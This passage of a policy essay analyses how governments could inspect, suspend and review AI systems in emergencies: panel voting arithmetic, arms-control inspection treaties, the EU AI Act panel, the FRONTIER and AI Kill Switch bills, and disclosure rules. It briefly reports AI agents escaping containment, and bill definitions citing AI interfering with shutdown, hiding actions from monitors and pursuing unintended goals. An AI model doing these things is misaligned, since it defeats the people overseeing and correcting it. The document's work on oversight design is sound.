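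Funding is a weaker point, because the Commission pays panel members only for tasks its AI Office requested. Members can also prepare a warning on their own initiative, but apparently without pay. A reviewer on emergency duty needs a fixed retainer, ideally one that is funded by a levy on all large developers and that neither those companies nor the official requesting inspections can withhold.

The Commission, which enforces the Act, also appoints the experts for renewable two-year terms. The panel is therefore better protected from AI companies than from the Commission. An expert who hopes for a second term might hesitate to issue a warning that the Commission would find awkward, for example during a trade dispute with the United States. A longer, non-renewable term would reduce that pressure.

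Reviewers also need security clearance before an emergency, since some of the evidence may be classified. But the government could remove a reviewer who keeps voting no by withdrawing their clearance. The law should require written reasons for any withdrawal, and a cleared substitute should come from a list drawn up in advance.

### The arithmetic of five votes

Suppose five reviewers judge a warning independently. Each recognises a real danger 80% of the time and wrongly sees one 20% of the time. These are invented figures, but they show how much the voting rule matters. The chance that at least three of the five recognise a real danger is

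10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five yes votes. Swapping 0.8 and 0.2 gives the chance of a false alarm.

| Votes required | Real dangers detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 99% | 26% |
| Three of five | 94% | 6% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.7% |
| One reviewer deciding alone | 80% | 20% |

Requiring three votes leads to fewer false alarms and fewer missed dangers than relying on one reviewer. Requiring four almost eliminates false alarms but misses more real dangers than one reviewer would.

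Because real attacks are rare, the share of approved inspections that find nothing can be higher than the 6% false-alarm rate. In the water example, the probability of a real attack after one utility's report was 1.8%. Each yes vote multiplies the odds of an attack by four (0.8 divided by 0.2), and each no vote divides them by four. The table below applies this to all five votes, then uses the earlier decision rule with a $1 billion loss and a 30% chance of averting it.

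| Votes in favour | Probability of a real attack | Highest cost the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03% | About $84,000 |
| Two | 0.4% | About $1.3 million |
| Three | 6.7% | About $20 million |
| Four | 54% | About $160 million |
| Five | 95% | About $285 million |

An attack is still unlikely after a three-to-two vote in favour of inspection, but the possible loss is large enough for that vote to justify most inspections. A $50,000 log search would be worthwhile with one vote in favour. If only one attack in ten would do a billion dollars of damage, the amount worth spending at each vote count falls to a tenth, so the log search needs two votes and a $20 million inspection needs all five. The number of votes required should therefore rise with the cost and intrusiveness of the inspection.

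These figures assume that the reviewers look at more than the utility's report. If they only read the report, they will tend to repeat its mistakes, so their votes will add little.

### When five votes are worth fewer

Reviewers who share information or an employer are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose that in half of all cases, all five rely on one briefing and vote the same way, so the group is then no more accurate than a single reviewer. Overall, requiring three votes would detect 87% of real dangers, with a false alarm rate of 13%. Shared mistakes affect the four-vote rule more, raising its false alarm rate from 0.7% to about 10%.

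A shared employer has a similar effect. If two of the five reviewers work for the same organisation and always vote together, the three-vote rule detects 90% of real dangers, with a 10% false-alarm rate. If three work for the same organisation and always vote together, their shared vote decides every case, so detection falls to 80% and the false-alarm rate rises to 20%, the same as for one reviewer.

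The EU panel could face this problem with the Hugging Face attack. Wijk helped write the outside investigation, which is probably the best account the other 59 members have. If it contains an error, a majority of 31 or more members could all be relying on that same error.

Reviewers can avoid some of this. They can record a provisional vote before they talk to each other, and one can check the utility's raw records while another calls its internet provider. They also should not all use the same AI model to read the logs, since they would then share its blind spots.

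### Two treaties with opposite defaults

Arms control offers two well-developed designs for voting on inspections. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless the convention's executive council votes to block it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO, 2023) instead requires its council to approve an inspection before it can begin.

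| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear test ban |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to block | 30 of 51 to approve |
| Time for the council to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| If the council is evenly split | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Notice before the team arrives | At least 12 hours | At least 24 hours |
| Possible penalty for an abusive request | Paying the cost | Paying for preparations, or losing the right to request inspections or sit on the council |

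An absent or undecided member in effect votes for an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention and against one under the nuclear test-ban treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes the requesting state and the inspected state from any decision to block an inspection, and the test-ban treaty lets both join the discussion but not vote.

The test-ban treaty also changes the default as an inspection proceeds. The inspectors must report within 25 days of the council's approval, and they then carry on unless a majority of the council votes within 72 hours to stop them. They need a new majority in favour to drill, which is much more intrusive, or to stay beyond 60 days. A similar rule would suit AI inspections well, with reviewers letting a log search continue unless they object but requiring a new vote before anyone runs tests on the weights.

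For the first decision, the better default depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If five reviewers all vote, requiring four to block an inspection is the same as requiring two to approve it, so the inspection goes ahead in 99% of real dangers and 26% of false alarms. This rule is acceptable for preserving records or searching them for one address, but it would be reckless for an inspection that could leak a dangerous model.

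### Managed access

Both treaties let the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to the inspection, an arrangement called managed access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter a room. It can also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings instead of visiting all of them. A challenge inspection can last up to 84 hours, so the two sides have to negotiate quickly.

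A state may restrict inspectors' access, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. The test-ban treaty expressly forbids states to use confidentiality to conceal a violation, and its inspectors must report how much access they received. They should start with the least intrusive procedures where they can and move to more intrusive ones only as necessary.

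An AI company could have similar rights and duties. If it blacked out customers' names and then refused to let a cleared reviewer check a sample of them, the inspector would report the refusal, and the reviewers could consider it when voting on the next step.

### Powers that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, but no state appears to have requested a challenge inspection under it. After a suspected chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies launched air strikes within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Nobody has used the test-ban treaty's inspections either, because the treaty has never entered into force. These designs are therefore careful but untested under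 pressure.

The voting rule favours the requesting state, so it probably has little to do with the lack of requests for challenge inspections. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, risks retaliation, and will be embarrassed if the team finds nothing. Some analysts worry that a power left unused for long enough will stop deterring anyone.

A water utility under attack has less to lose by asking for help than a government does by accusing another government. But a national official who depends on an AI company's cooperation or products might be just as reluctant to raise a warning as a foreign ministry. Letting victims and outside evaluators bring warnings directly to the reviewers would help. As in the treaties, abuse should carry a penalty, but only for invented warnings, not honest mistakes.

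### The European scientific panel

The AI Act already connects a vote by experts to a series of powers over general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The steps run from a warning to removal from the market:

1. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.
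2. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the company to hand over documents and information.
3. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to it, including its source code.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The implementing regulation requires a simple majority of all the panel's members for an alert, or 31 of the present 60. Only one third of the members, or 20, must authorise the expert leading the task to start a request for information.

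A majority vote of the panel obliges the AI Office to consider its warning, but the panel is an advisory body and can't order any of the later steps itself. The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert or a request for information. It may close an alert without taking action, and it can refuse a request as unnecessary or disproportionate. If it asks for more evidence, the two weeks don't start until it has received everything.

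The confidentiality rules may also weaken that vote. When the panel obtains documents from a company, only the lead expert and two contributors may read them. If an alert depends on those documents, up to 57 of the 60 members must vote on evidence they haven't seen. Thirty-one votes would be extremely reliable if they were independent, but votes based on what three people say add little to the judgment of those three. If the three readers decide by majority and each has the 80% and 20% rates used above, they detect about 90% of real dangers and raise a false alarm about 10% of the time. A smaller panel whose members could all read the evidence would be more informative and no more likely to leak it.

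Inspectors' access to a company's premises depends on what they are inspecting. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can visit premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system built by the company that made the underlying model. These powers seem to cover the agents in the water example, since the company trained the model itself. For investigations of a model alone, the article describes only requests for information, evaluations and the measures that follow, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for obstruction.

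### What Europe had done by December 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. The Commission asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on the market.

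Questions about the escaped agents came later. The panel held a special meeting about loss of control on October 9. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission contacted Anthropic and OpenAI about the incidents that month. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked them specific questions on November 6. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires but that the Commission still did not have complete information. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

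According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, panel members contributed to the Commission's requests for information about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

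The Commission has announced no qualified alert, no evaluation under Article 92 and no restriction under Article 93. Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, but a spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups and researchers, who want the Commission to go further if necessary, up to removing models from the market. They also ask for the capacity to check what companies say, because the most demanding obligations rest on the companies' own declarations.

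Companies may dispute whether the Act applies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official answered that the Act does apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The argument is reasonable, but if the Commission has no authority until a model has escaped, the panel can't use these powers to inspect a dangerous test that is still contained.

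### Whether a quorum is too slow

The most serious objection to quorum review is that it is too slow for some emergencies. If an attacker needs only one more password to break into a utility, a decision that takes two weeks, as in the EU, or 96 hours, as in the test-ban council, would come too late. Even a panel of five may be hard to assemble in the middle of the night.

The delay can be put into numbers. Suppose each of the five reviewers has a 70% chance of answering within an hour and is as accurate as before. An inspection would go ahead within that hour at these rates:

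| Rule | If the danger is real | If it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Three must approve | 61% | 2% |
| Two must approve | 88% | 15% |
| Goes ahead unless four object | 99.8% | 73% |

Requiring three votes misses 39% of the real dangers within that hour, mostly because reviewers are asleep or out of reach. Counting silence as consent avoids this but also approves most of the false alarms. The two-vote rule is a fair compromise if it authorises only a limited inspection. Two votes could allow records to be preserved and the company to search for named network addresses, and this permission would lapse after 24 hours unless three reviewers confirmed it. Reading customers' transcripts would need three votes from the start, and anything that exposed the weights would need four or five.

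This also addresses much of the concern about delay, because the measures needed in the first hour are usually the mild ones. If getting even two votes would take too long, the official can ask the operator to block its agents from the threatened network while the reviewers look at the evidence.

Preparation matters as much as the voting rule. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention can send a team to investigate an alleged chemical attack in under 24 hours because it has a standing division of inspectors with its own budget, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). Governments may struggle to build an equivalent for AI. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments find hard to provide. A rota of five paid reviewers is much cheaper than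 an inspectorate, but their votes achieve nothing without trained people ready to carry out the inspection.

If the threshold is low, the official may look for friendly reviewers. If the official could approach any of 60 experts and needed only two approvals, at least two experts would almost certainly approve a false alarm. The panel should therefore be small and named in advance, every request should go to all its members at once, and the record should show how each one voted. An official might also split a large search into small steps that each need only two votes. To prevent that, a second request about the same company within a few days should need three votes.

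A power shared among several people can also go unused. Perez describes how a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, which anyone was allowed to press, and he died ten days later. A panel needs one named reviewer on duty each night who must answer the call, look at the evidence and contact the others.

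In the water example, that reviewer gets a call from the second utility at 1 a.m. and alerts the other four. By 1:40 one of them has confirmed the password attempts in the utility's raw records, and the two of them vote for a search limited to the two utilities' addresses. The company can still object, but it must preserve its logs immediately. In the morning the other three reviewers see the request, the company's objection and the account code the search found. A third vote would let an inspector read that customer's sessions. Without a third vote, the order lapses the next night and the inspector gets no more information from the company.

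## Review and disclosure after an emergency order

In an emergency, an official might search a company's logs or suspend its model before the company can properly contest the reasons. Many legal systems allow this, provided that the official justifies the action afterwards and the company gets a prompt review.

Someone independent of the official who issued the emergency order must review the reasons for it. If the official can satisfy the review by filing a form, it is only a formality. The review needs a deadline, because a ruling after six months can't restore the time the company has lost. The order should expire unless the official defends it. The reviewer also needs the power to grant remedies, such as lifting a suspension or making inspectors delete what they copied.

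As far as the public record shows, the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models had no expiry date or scheduled review, and the government never published the finding behind it. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the directive's legal basis and that a legal technology company, Legion LegalTech, filed a federal lawsuit. The Commerce Department ended the controls after 18 days at its own discretion.

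### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would set a timetable for such orders. The Commerce Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which would take effect before the Secretary has made a full finding. The times in the table run from the day the company receives this order.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
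| Up to 72 hours after a verifier identifies an imminent catastrophic risk | The verifier refers the matter to the Secretary |
| No deadline | The Secretary decides whether to act |
| Day 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| Day 3 | Congressional committees must have the order and the reasons for it |
| Day 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| Day 40 | Latest decision, if the company waited until day 10 |
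| Day 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless it has ended sooner or a final order has replaced it |
| Day 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers, who must refer an imminent danger as soon as practicable and within 72 hours at the latest. That outer limit is generous. The Secretary doesn't have to wait for a referral.

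The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk, without a technical assessment. The Secretary must normally warn the company first and let it respond or fix the problem. If there is no time, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer the company that chance soon afterwards. Every order must describe the source of the danger and state what would end the restriction. The bill therefore covers how a stopped system returns to use, which most of the rules Perez surveyed do not. It also gives the Secretary 14 days to answer a company's request to lift an order.

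At the hearing, the Secretary must give the company all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The bill makes no exception here for classified evidence, which is good for the company but may be hard to carry out. The larger weakness is that the Secretary also decides whether the evidence is adequate, with or without a hearing officer whom the Secretary has chosen, so the burden of proof means much less.

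To extend the restriction beyond the provisional order's 45 days, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings before the provisional order expires. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

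The company can sue in the federal district court in Washington only after a final order, and the court must set a schedule within ten days. Suing does not suspend the order, and disobeying it could cost the company $10 million a day. The court can overturn the order only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, so an order the judge thinks is wrong can still stand if the Secretary's reasoning was defensible.

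If a provisional order ends without a final one, courts can review it only on a claim that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The 18-day dispute over Fable 5 would have fitted within the provisional period. At a hypothetical $5 million a day, a mistaken suspension order would cost a company $15 million if an independent judge lifted it on day 3, and $225 million if it ran to day 45.

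A judge ruling on day 3 would have less evidence and might release a dangerous model. But the bill already allows orders limited to particular users, purposes or means of access, so a judge with doubts could narrow the order instead of lifting it. In the water example, the judge could let the company run its agents again everywhere except on industrial control systems.

### What stays out of public view

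The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind an order, but not provisional orders that lapse. A Secretary who has made an embarrassing mistake therefore has a reason to let the order lapse on day 45 instead of rescinding it on day 20 and publishing an explanation. The bill requires the Secretary to rescind an order once the danger has passed, but no court could enforce that duty during the provisional period.

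Within three days, four congressional committees would receive the order, the reasons for it, any technical assessment and any explanation for acting without warning. They would learn the outcome within seven days of the order's end and receive a report on all such orders twice a year. The committees couldn't lift an order, but they could call the Secretary to explain it. That power is a real constraint if they are willing to use it against an administration of their own party.

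The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over a restriction imposed any other way. This rule would have been a strong argument against the June directive, though the government might have answered that it was acting on a different concern, such as foreign access to the models.

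An informal request is harder to control than an order. Lau, Frame and Lennett report that in the same month the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. According to Perez, OpenAI complied under protest. The bill covers any action that has the effect of limiting a model, which might include strong pressure. But a company that wants the government's goodwill is unlikely to sue over a request it has already accepted, and a request produces no order for Congress to receive or a court to review.

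### A power to suspend but not to look

The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend a model but adds no power to inspect it. The Secretary might get access indirectly, by writing an order that ends once an independent party has searched the logs. The bill neither provides for that nor clearly forbids it. It would be a poor arrangement, because the Secretary would have to restrict the system in order to inspect it.

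Under the bill, a company must hire a verifier if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the past three years. The verifier reports at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate. The Under Secretary for AI Security, a new post at the Commerce Department, can require an extra assessment at any time, including after a serious incident. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can then ask for the unredacted report and the material behind it, so the government could see company records without sending its own inspectors.

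Parts of this route are slow. A verifier has seven days to report after concluding that its earlier assessment no longer holds. The company then has 21 days from receiving the report to send the government its response and the verifier's opinion of that response. The extra assessments have no deadline. Verifiers also study a company's safeguards in general. They would probably be good at finding out why a company's monitoring had missed an attack, but the bill does not prepare them to identify an account overnight.

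Smaller developers are outside this system. The company in the water example rents its servers and may well fall short of the $10 billion threshold. It might still need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety plan, but the Secretary couldn't order an extra assessment. The Secretary could suspend the company's model, cutting off every customer, but couldn't use this bill to search one night's logs. An inspection power subject to the same deadlines would let the Secretary try the milder measure first.

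The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Officials may raise that figure but not lower it, so if developers find ways to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the Secretary would have no emergency power over them.

None of this is law, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. Since then, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has been rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would keep stricter state laws in force and widen incident reporting. As of late November, Trahan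 had published an outline but no new bill text, so the July procedures could still change. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, when a Democratic majority takes over the House.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A rival bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would let the Homeland Security Secretary issue emergency orders to AI companies. If the Secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, he or she could order a company to suspend accounts or shut down a system. This could happen before anyone is hurt, because several of the listed incidents don't require harm. These include an AI system interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended behaviour would also qualify.

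The definition of a covered incident leaves out the theft of a model's weights by a human and anything that happens within a structured test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began in such a test. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that attack, so it would be odd if the bill didn't cover it.

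The duty to preserve evidence is the most useful provision for investigators. A company that receives an order must save the model's weights and telemetry as soon as practicable. Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes preserving forensic records as a way to learn from failures. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section contains no equivalent duty.

The bill doesn't define "telemetry", which usually means the data a system records about its own operation, so a company might argue that it excludes customers' prompts. The duty to preserve telemetry also begins only when the company receives the order. A company has 15 days to report an incident, so if it deletes its logs after 30 days, half of that period could pass before the government learns of the incident. A better rule would require the company to preserve all relevant records once it suspects a serious incident, and would explicitly cover prompts,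 tool use and timestamps.

The bill requires an audit, on-site inspection or other review after an order, but only to check that the company obeyed it. Separate powers to investigate and to subpoena documents and testimony would be more useful for finding out what happened. The bill is therefore stronger on access than the FRONTIER Act's emergency section.

The review provisions are weaker. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request is denied if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can go to a federal appeals court without waiting for that answer, which is an advantage over the FRONTIER Act. But the order stays in force in the meantime and has no expiry date. The Secretary must report to Congress, with no deadline, and doesn't have to disclose anything to the public. A fine of up to $20 million a day would discourage the company from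 testing the order by disobeying it.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends, but it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership in January and will be well placed to reintroduce it.

### Emergency surveillance and the judge who comes later

Governments have much more experience with urgent surveillance, which often has to begin before a judge can approve it. In the United States, section 105(e) of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the Attorney General authorise emergency electronic surveillance without a court order. The Attorney General must reasonably conclude that there isn't time to get an order and that the facts would justify one, and must inform a judge at the time. The government then has seven days to apply to the court. Without a court order, the surveillance must stop when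 the government has the information it wanted, the judge refuses the application or the seven days run out, whichever comes first.

This power is separate from Section 702 of the same Act, which lapsed in June 2026, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett. The emergency power changes when the judge rules but not how much evidence the government needs. The FRONTIER Act relaxes both the timing of review and the evidence requirement, since the Secretary can act on a preliminary determination.

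If the judge refuses to approve the emergency order, the government generally can't use what it collected as evidence. It also can't use information about Americans without their consent, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves. The judge must have notice sent to the Americans named in the application, though the government can have this postponed and eventually waived by showing good cause.

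In the United Kingdom, a minister's interception warrant normally needs approval from a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge. Under sections 24 and 25 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an urgent warrant can take effect first, but a commissioner must rule by the end of the third working day after the minister issued it. If the commissioner refuses approval, the warrant ends, and the commissioner can order officials to destroy what they collected or can set conditions on keeping it. What officials did under the warrant before the refusal remains lawful.

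| Regime | Who reviews first | Time limit | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The Secretary who issued the order | 30 days from the company's request | The provisional order ends by day 45 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The Secretary who issued the order | Five days from the company's petition | The order continues |
| US emergency surveillance | A judge | The government must apply within seven days | Surveillance stops after seven days |
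| UK urgent interception | A judicial commissioner | Third working day | The warrant ends after the fifth working day |

Judges seldom reject applications outright. The Administrative Office of the US Courts counted 1,614 applications to the surveillance court in 2017. Judges rejected 26 (1.6%), rejected another 50 in part and modified 391, so they changed or rejected about 29% in all. These public figures cover every kind of application and don't list emergency cases or later refusals separately, though the Attorney General must report both to congressional committees. Britain's commissioner must report each year how many warrants the commissioners considered and approved, but doesn't have to count urgent ones separately.

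A low refusal rate alone doesn't show whether judges approve almost anything or officials bring only strong cases because they expect a judge to read them. The 391 modifications are some evidence that judges were reading the applications. But neither system is proof that later approval catches bad emergency decisions, because the public can't see how the emergency cases ended.

Deadlines also tend to get longer. The 1978 US surveillance law gave the Attorney General 24 hours to apply for court approval. Congress extended this to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. A 45-day order would already be much longer than that at the start.

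An AI inspection should be easier to review fairly than a wiretap. The target of a wiretap can't know about it, so the judge hears only from the government. An AI company has to know about an inspection to open its logs, and can argue its side before the judge. Its customers are more like wiretap targets, because inspectors may read their conversations without their knowledge. The company may not defend them very hard if it wants the matter over quickly, so the judge could appoint a lawyer to argue for them.

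Judges who review a search afterwards know what it found, and a search that uncovered an attack will look justified even if the official was guessing. To prevent this, the official should send the judge the reasons before anyone opens the logs. The official might also record an estimate of the probability of a real attack. One estimate proves little, but if an official puts the chance at about 24% in each of 50 cases, roughly 12 should turn out to be real attacks. If only two do, either the official or the people raising the alarms are exaggerating.

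### Who should learn what, and when

No single report can serve everyone, because the people involved need different information at different times. A reasonable schedule would be:

| Recipient | When | What they should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | With the order | The suspected danger, the evidence or a usable summary, the limits of the order and how to contest it |
| People still in danger | At once | Whatever they need to protect themselves |
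| Legislature | Within three days | The order and the full reasons, with secret material in a separate annex |
| Customers whose records inspectors read | Within 30 days, unless a judge allows a delay | Which records inspectors read, why, and who has copies |
| Public | A short notice within a week and a full account within 90 days | What happened, what officials did and whether they were right |

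The operator comes first because it can correct a mistake. If the official's evidence is a list of network addresses and the operator knows that two of them now belong to somebody else, it can say so within minutes.

The full public account should cover the warning, the alternatives the official rejected, the records inspectors examined and what they found. It should also state how reviewers voted, what inspectors copied and when they deleted the copies. Inspections that find nothing should have a public account too. Otherwise the public would see only the successes and could not tell whether one inspection in two finds a real attack or one in fifty.

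In the water example, other utilities should learn that same night about the attack on the control interface and which network addresses to block. If an innocent customer's agents had read a malicious web page, the company should tell that customer at once, because its other agents may be reading the same page. If the customer ordered the attack, it is a suspect, and a judge could postpone notifying it while the police investigate. The public would learn some weeks later that two utilities had raised an alarm, that inspectors had searched two nights of logs and read one customer's sessions, and that nobody had opened the model's weights.

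### Objections to disclosure

Disclosure can help attackers. If officials had published the exact wording that got past Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic trained a new classifier, anyone could have copied it. This risk is a reason to delay publishing technical details until the company has had time to fix the flaw, as software researchers routinely do, but it doesn't justify hiding the order's existence or the kind of harm the official feared. For example, the government could have stated in June whether it had tested other models for the same ability, and that statement would not have shown anyone how to bypass a safeguard.

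Investigative methods are harder to disclose than flaws, which a company can repair, because attackers who learn of a method can evade it from then on. If they learn that utilities plant the names of imaginary pumps on their web pages, they will start checking which pumps exist. Such details may need to stay secret for years. A judge and the legislature should still see them, and the public account should state that it leaves out a method.

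The objection about trade secrets is weaker, since an account of a log search rarely needs to include any. Where a secret does matter, the FRONTIER Act would allow redactions that come with a description and a justification. But the Secretary would decide what to redact from the Secretary's own orders. If officials think a company has redacted too much from a verifier's report, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions, but the bill offers no such check on the Secretary. Readers couldn't tell whether a redaction justified by "national security" hid a real secret or an embarrassing error. Someone outside the department should compare the redacted and unredacted orders and state publicly whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's conclusions. METR and Redwood secured the right to make a similar statement about OpenAI's redactions.

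The strongest objection is that disclosure can harm an operator that did nothing wrong. Suppose an attacker forged the addresses that led to the AI company. A headline linking the company to an attack on drinking water could drive away customers, and a correction three months later would get much less attention. If nobody outside has noticed the inspection, the early public notice could omit the company's name. A company cleared by the inspection could choose whether the full account names it. The legislature should always get the names, because otherwise nobody could notice an official who kept inspecting the same political opponent.

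An operator can't remain anonymous when a halt takes its popular product offline. Withholding the reason may then harm the operator more than publishing it, since customers will assume the worst and the operator will have no official finding to rebut. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the official should withdraw it within days and give the withdrawal the same prominence as the original order.

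## Who answers when something goes wrong

An official who withdraws a mistaken suspicion can help restore the operator's reputation, but the operator still bears the losses the mistake caused. In other failures, such as when an agency receives a good warning and does nothing, the public bears the loss. The table lists six failures and who is answerable for each under current law, mainly in the United States.

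| Failure | Who answers now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| An agency ignores a warning | Usually nobody, unless a law required the agency to act | The agency may have no power to act |
| A false alarm costs the operator money | The operator bears the loss | No general right to compensation |
| An inspector leaks secrets | The inspector, through prosecution, dismissal or a lawsuit | The inspector may be unable to pay |
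| Someone alters or destroys evidence | That person, if they meant to obstruct an investigation | Routine deletion, and changes made by AI agents |
| The inspection itself does harm | The organisation that ran it, if it was careless | Blame is hard to divide between inspector and developer |
| A model has no single operator | Whoever runs the harmful copy | Nobody may be able to find that person or recall the model |

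### A warning nobody acted on

Suppose the first water utility had reported its intrusion to California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports under SB 53. The office must review reports from AI developers, but reviewing reports from anyone else is optional, so it could legally leave the utility's report unread. If the office did read the report, it could forward it to another agency, but SB 53 gives the office no power to enter the company, search its logs or halt its agents.

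New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has a similar gap. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The legislature's original version also prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that rule. According to Perez, state AI laws generally create duties to report, assess or disclose but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, recognises the risks of frontier models and agents but doesn't specify who may order a halt. The EU's scientific panel can raise an alarm but can't compel access.

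An agency can hardly be blamed for inaction if it has no power to act, and even with that power it is hard to sue. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but its discretionary function exception excludes decisions that involve policy judgement. The exception almost certainly covers deciding which of a hundred warnings to investigate. California's Government Code similarly protects public bodies from claims that they failed to inspect someone else's property for hazards.

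The exception doesn't protect an official who ignores a mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from a vaccine, and the family alleged that the government had licensed it without first receiving test data that its own rules required. The Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. If a statute stated that an official "shall" review every credible warning within 24 hours, a victim might have a case against an agency that left one unread. Most emergency powers use "may", partly because legislators don't want officials to halt systems just to avoid a lawsuit. A reasonable compromise would be to require officials to review each credible warning and answer it in writing, but let them judge whether to intervene.

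An operator that hides an incident is easier to penalise, because California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including a failure to report. But only the attorney general can bring that case, and a resident who drank contaminated water would have to sue and prove ordinary negligence.

Employees who warn the authorities risk losing their jobs, and the law protects some more than others. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, but it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It probably doesn't cover an engineer who maintains the login system and discovers a hijacked account. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside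 evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak, who says that OpenAI's only stated reason for firing him was how he communicated with METR, would therefore probably have to rely on another law. New York's general whistleblower law is broader, and protects any employee who tells a supervisor or public body about what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

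Congress may also override the state laws before it passes anything stronger. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator thezvi doubts that a leaked draft bill by Anthropic, a variation on the FRONTIER Act, would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace.

### How often nobody stops a harmful system

Perez tried to measure how often a harmful AI system runs without anyone stopping it, starting with about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and keeping 1,213. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently, following a protocol Perez had fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the incidents, or about 970, they found no instance of anyone stopping the system.

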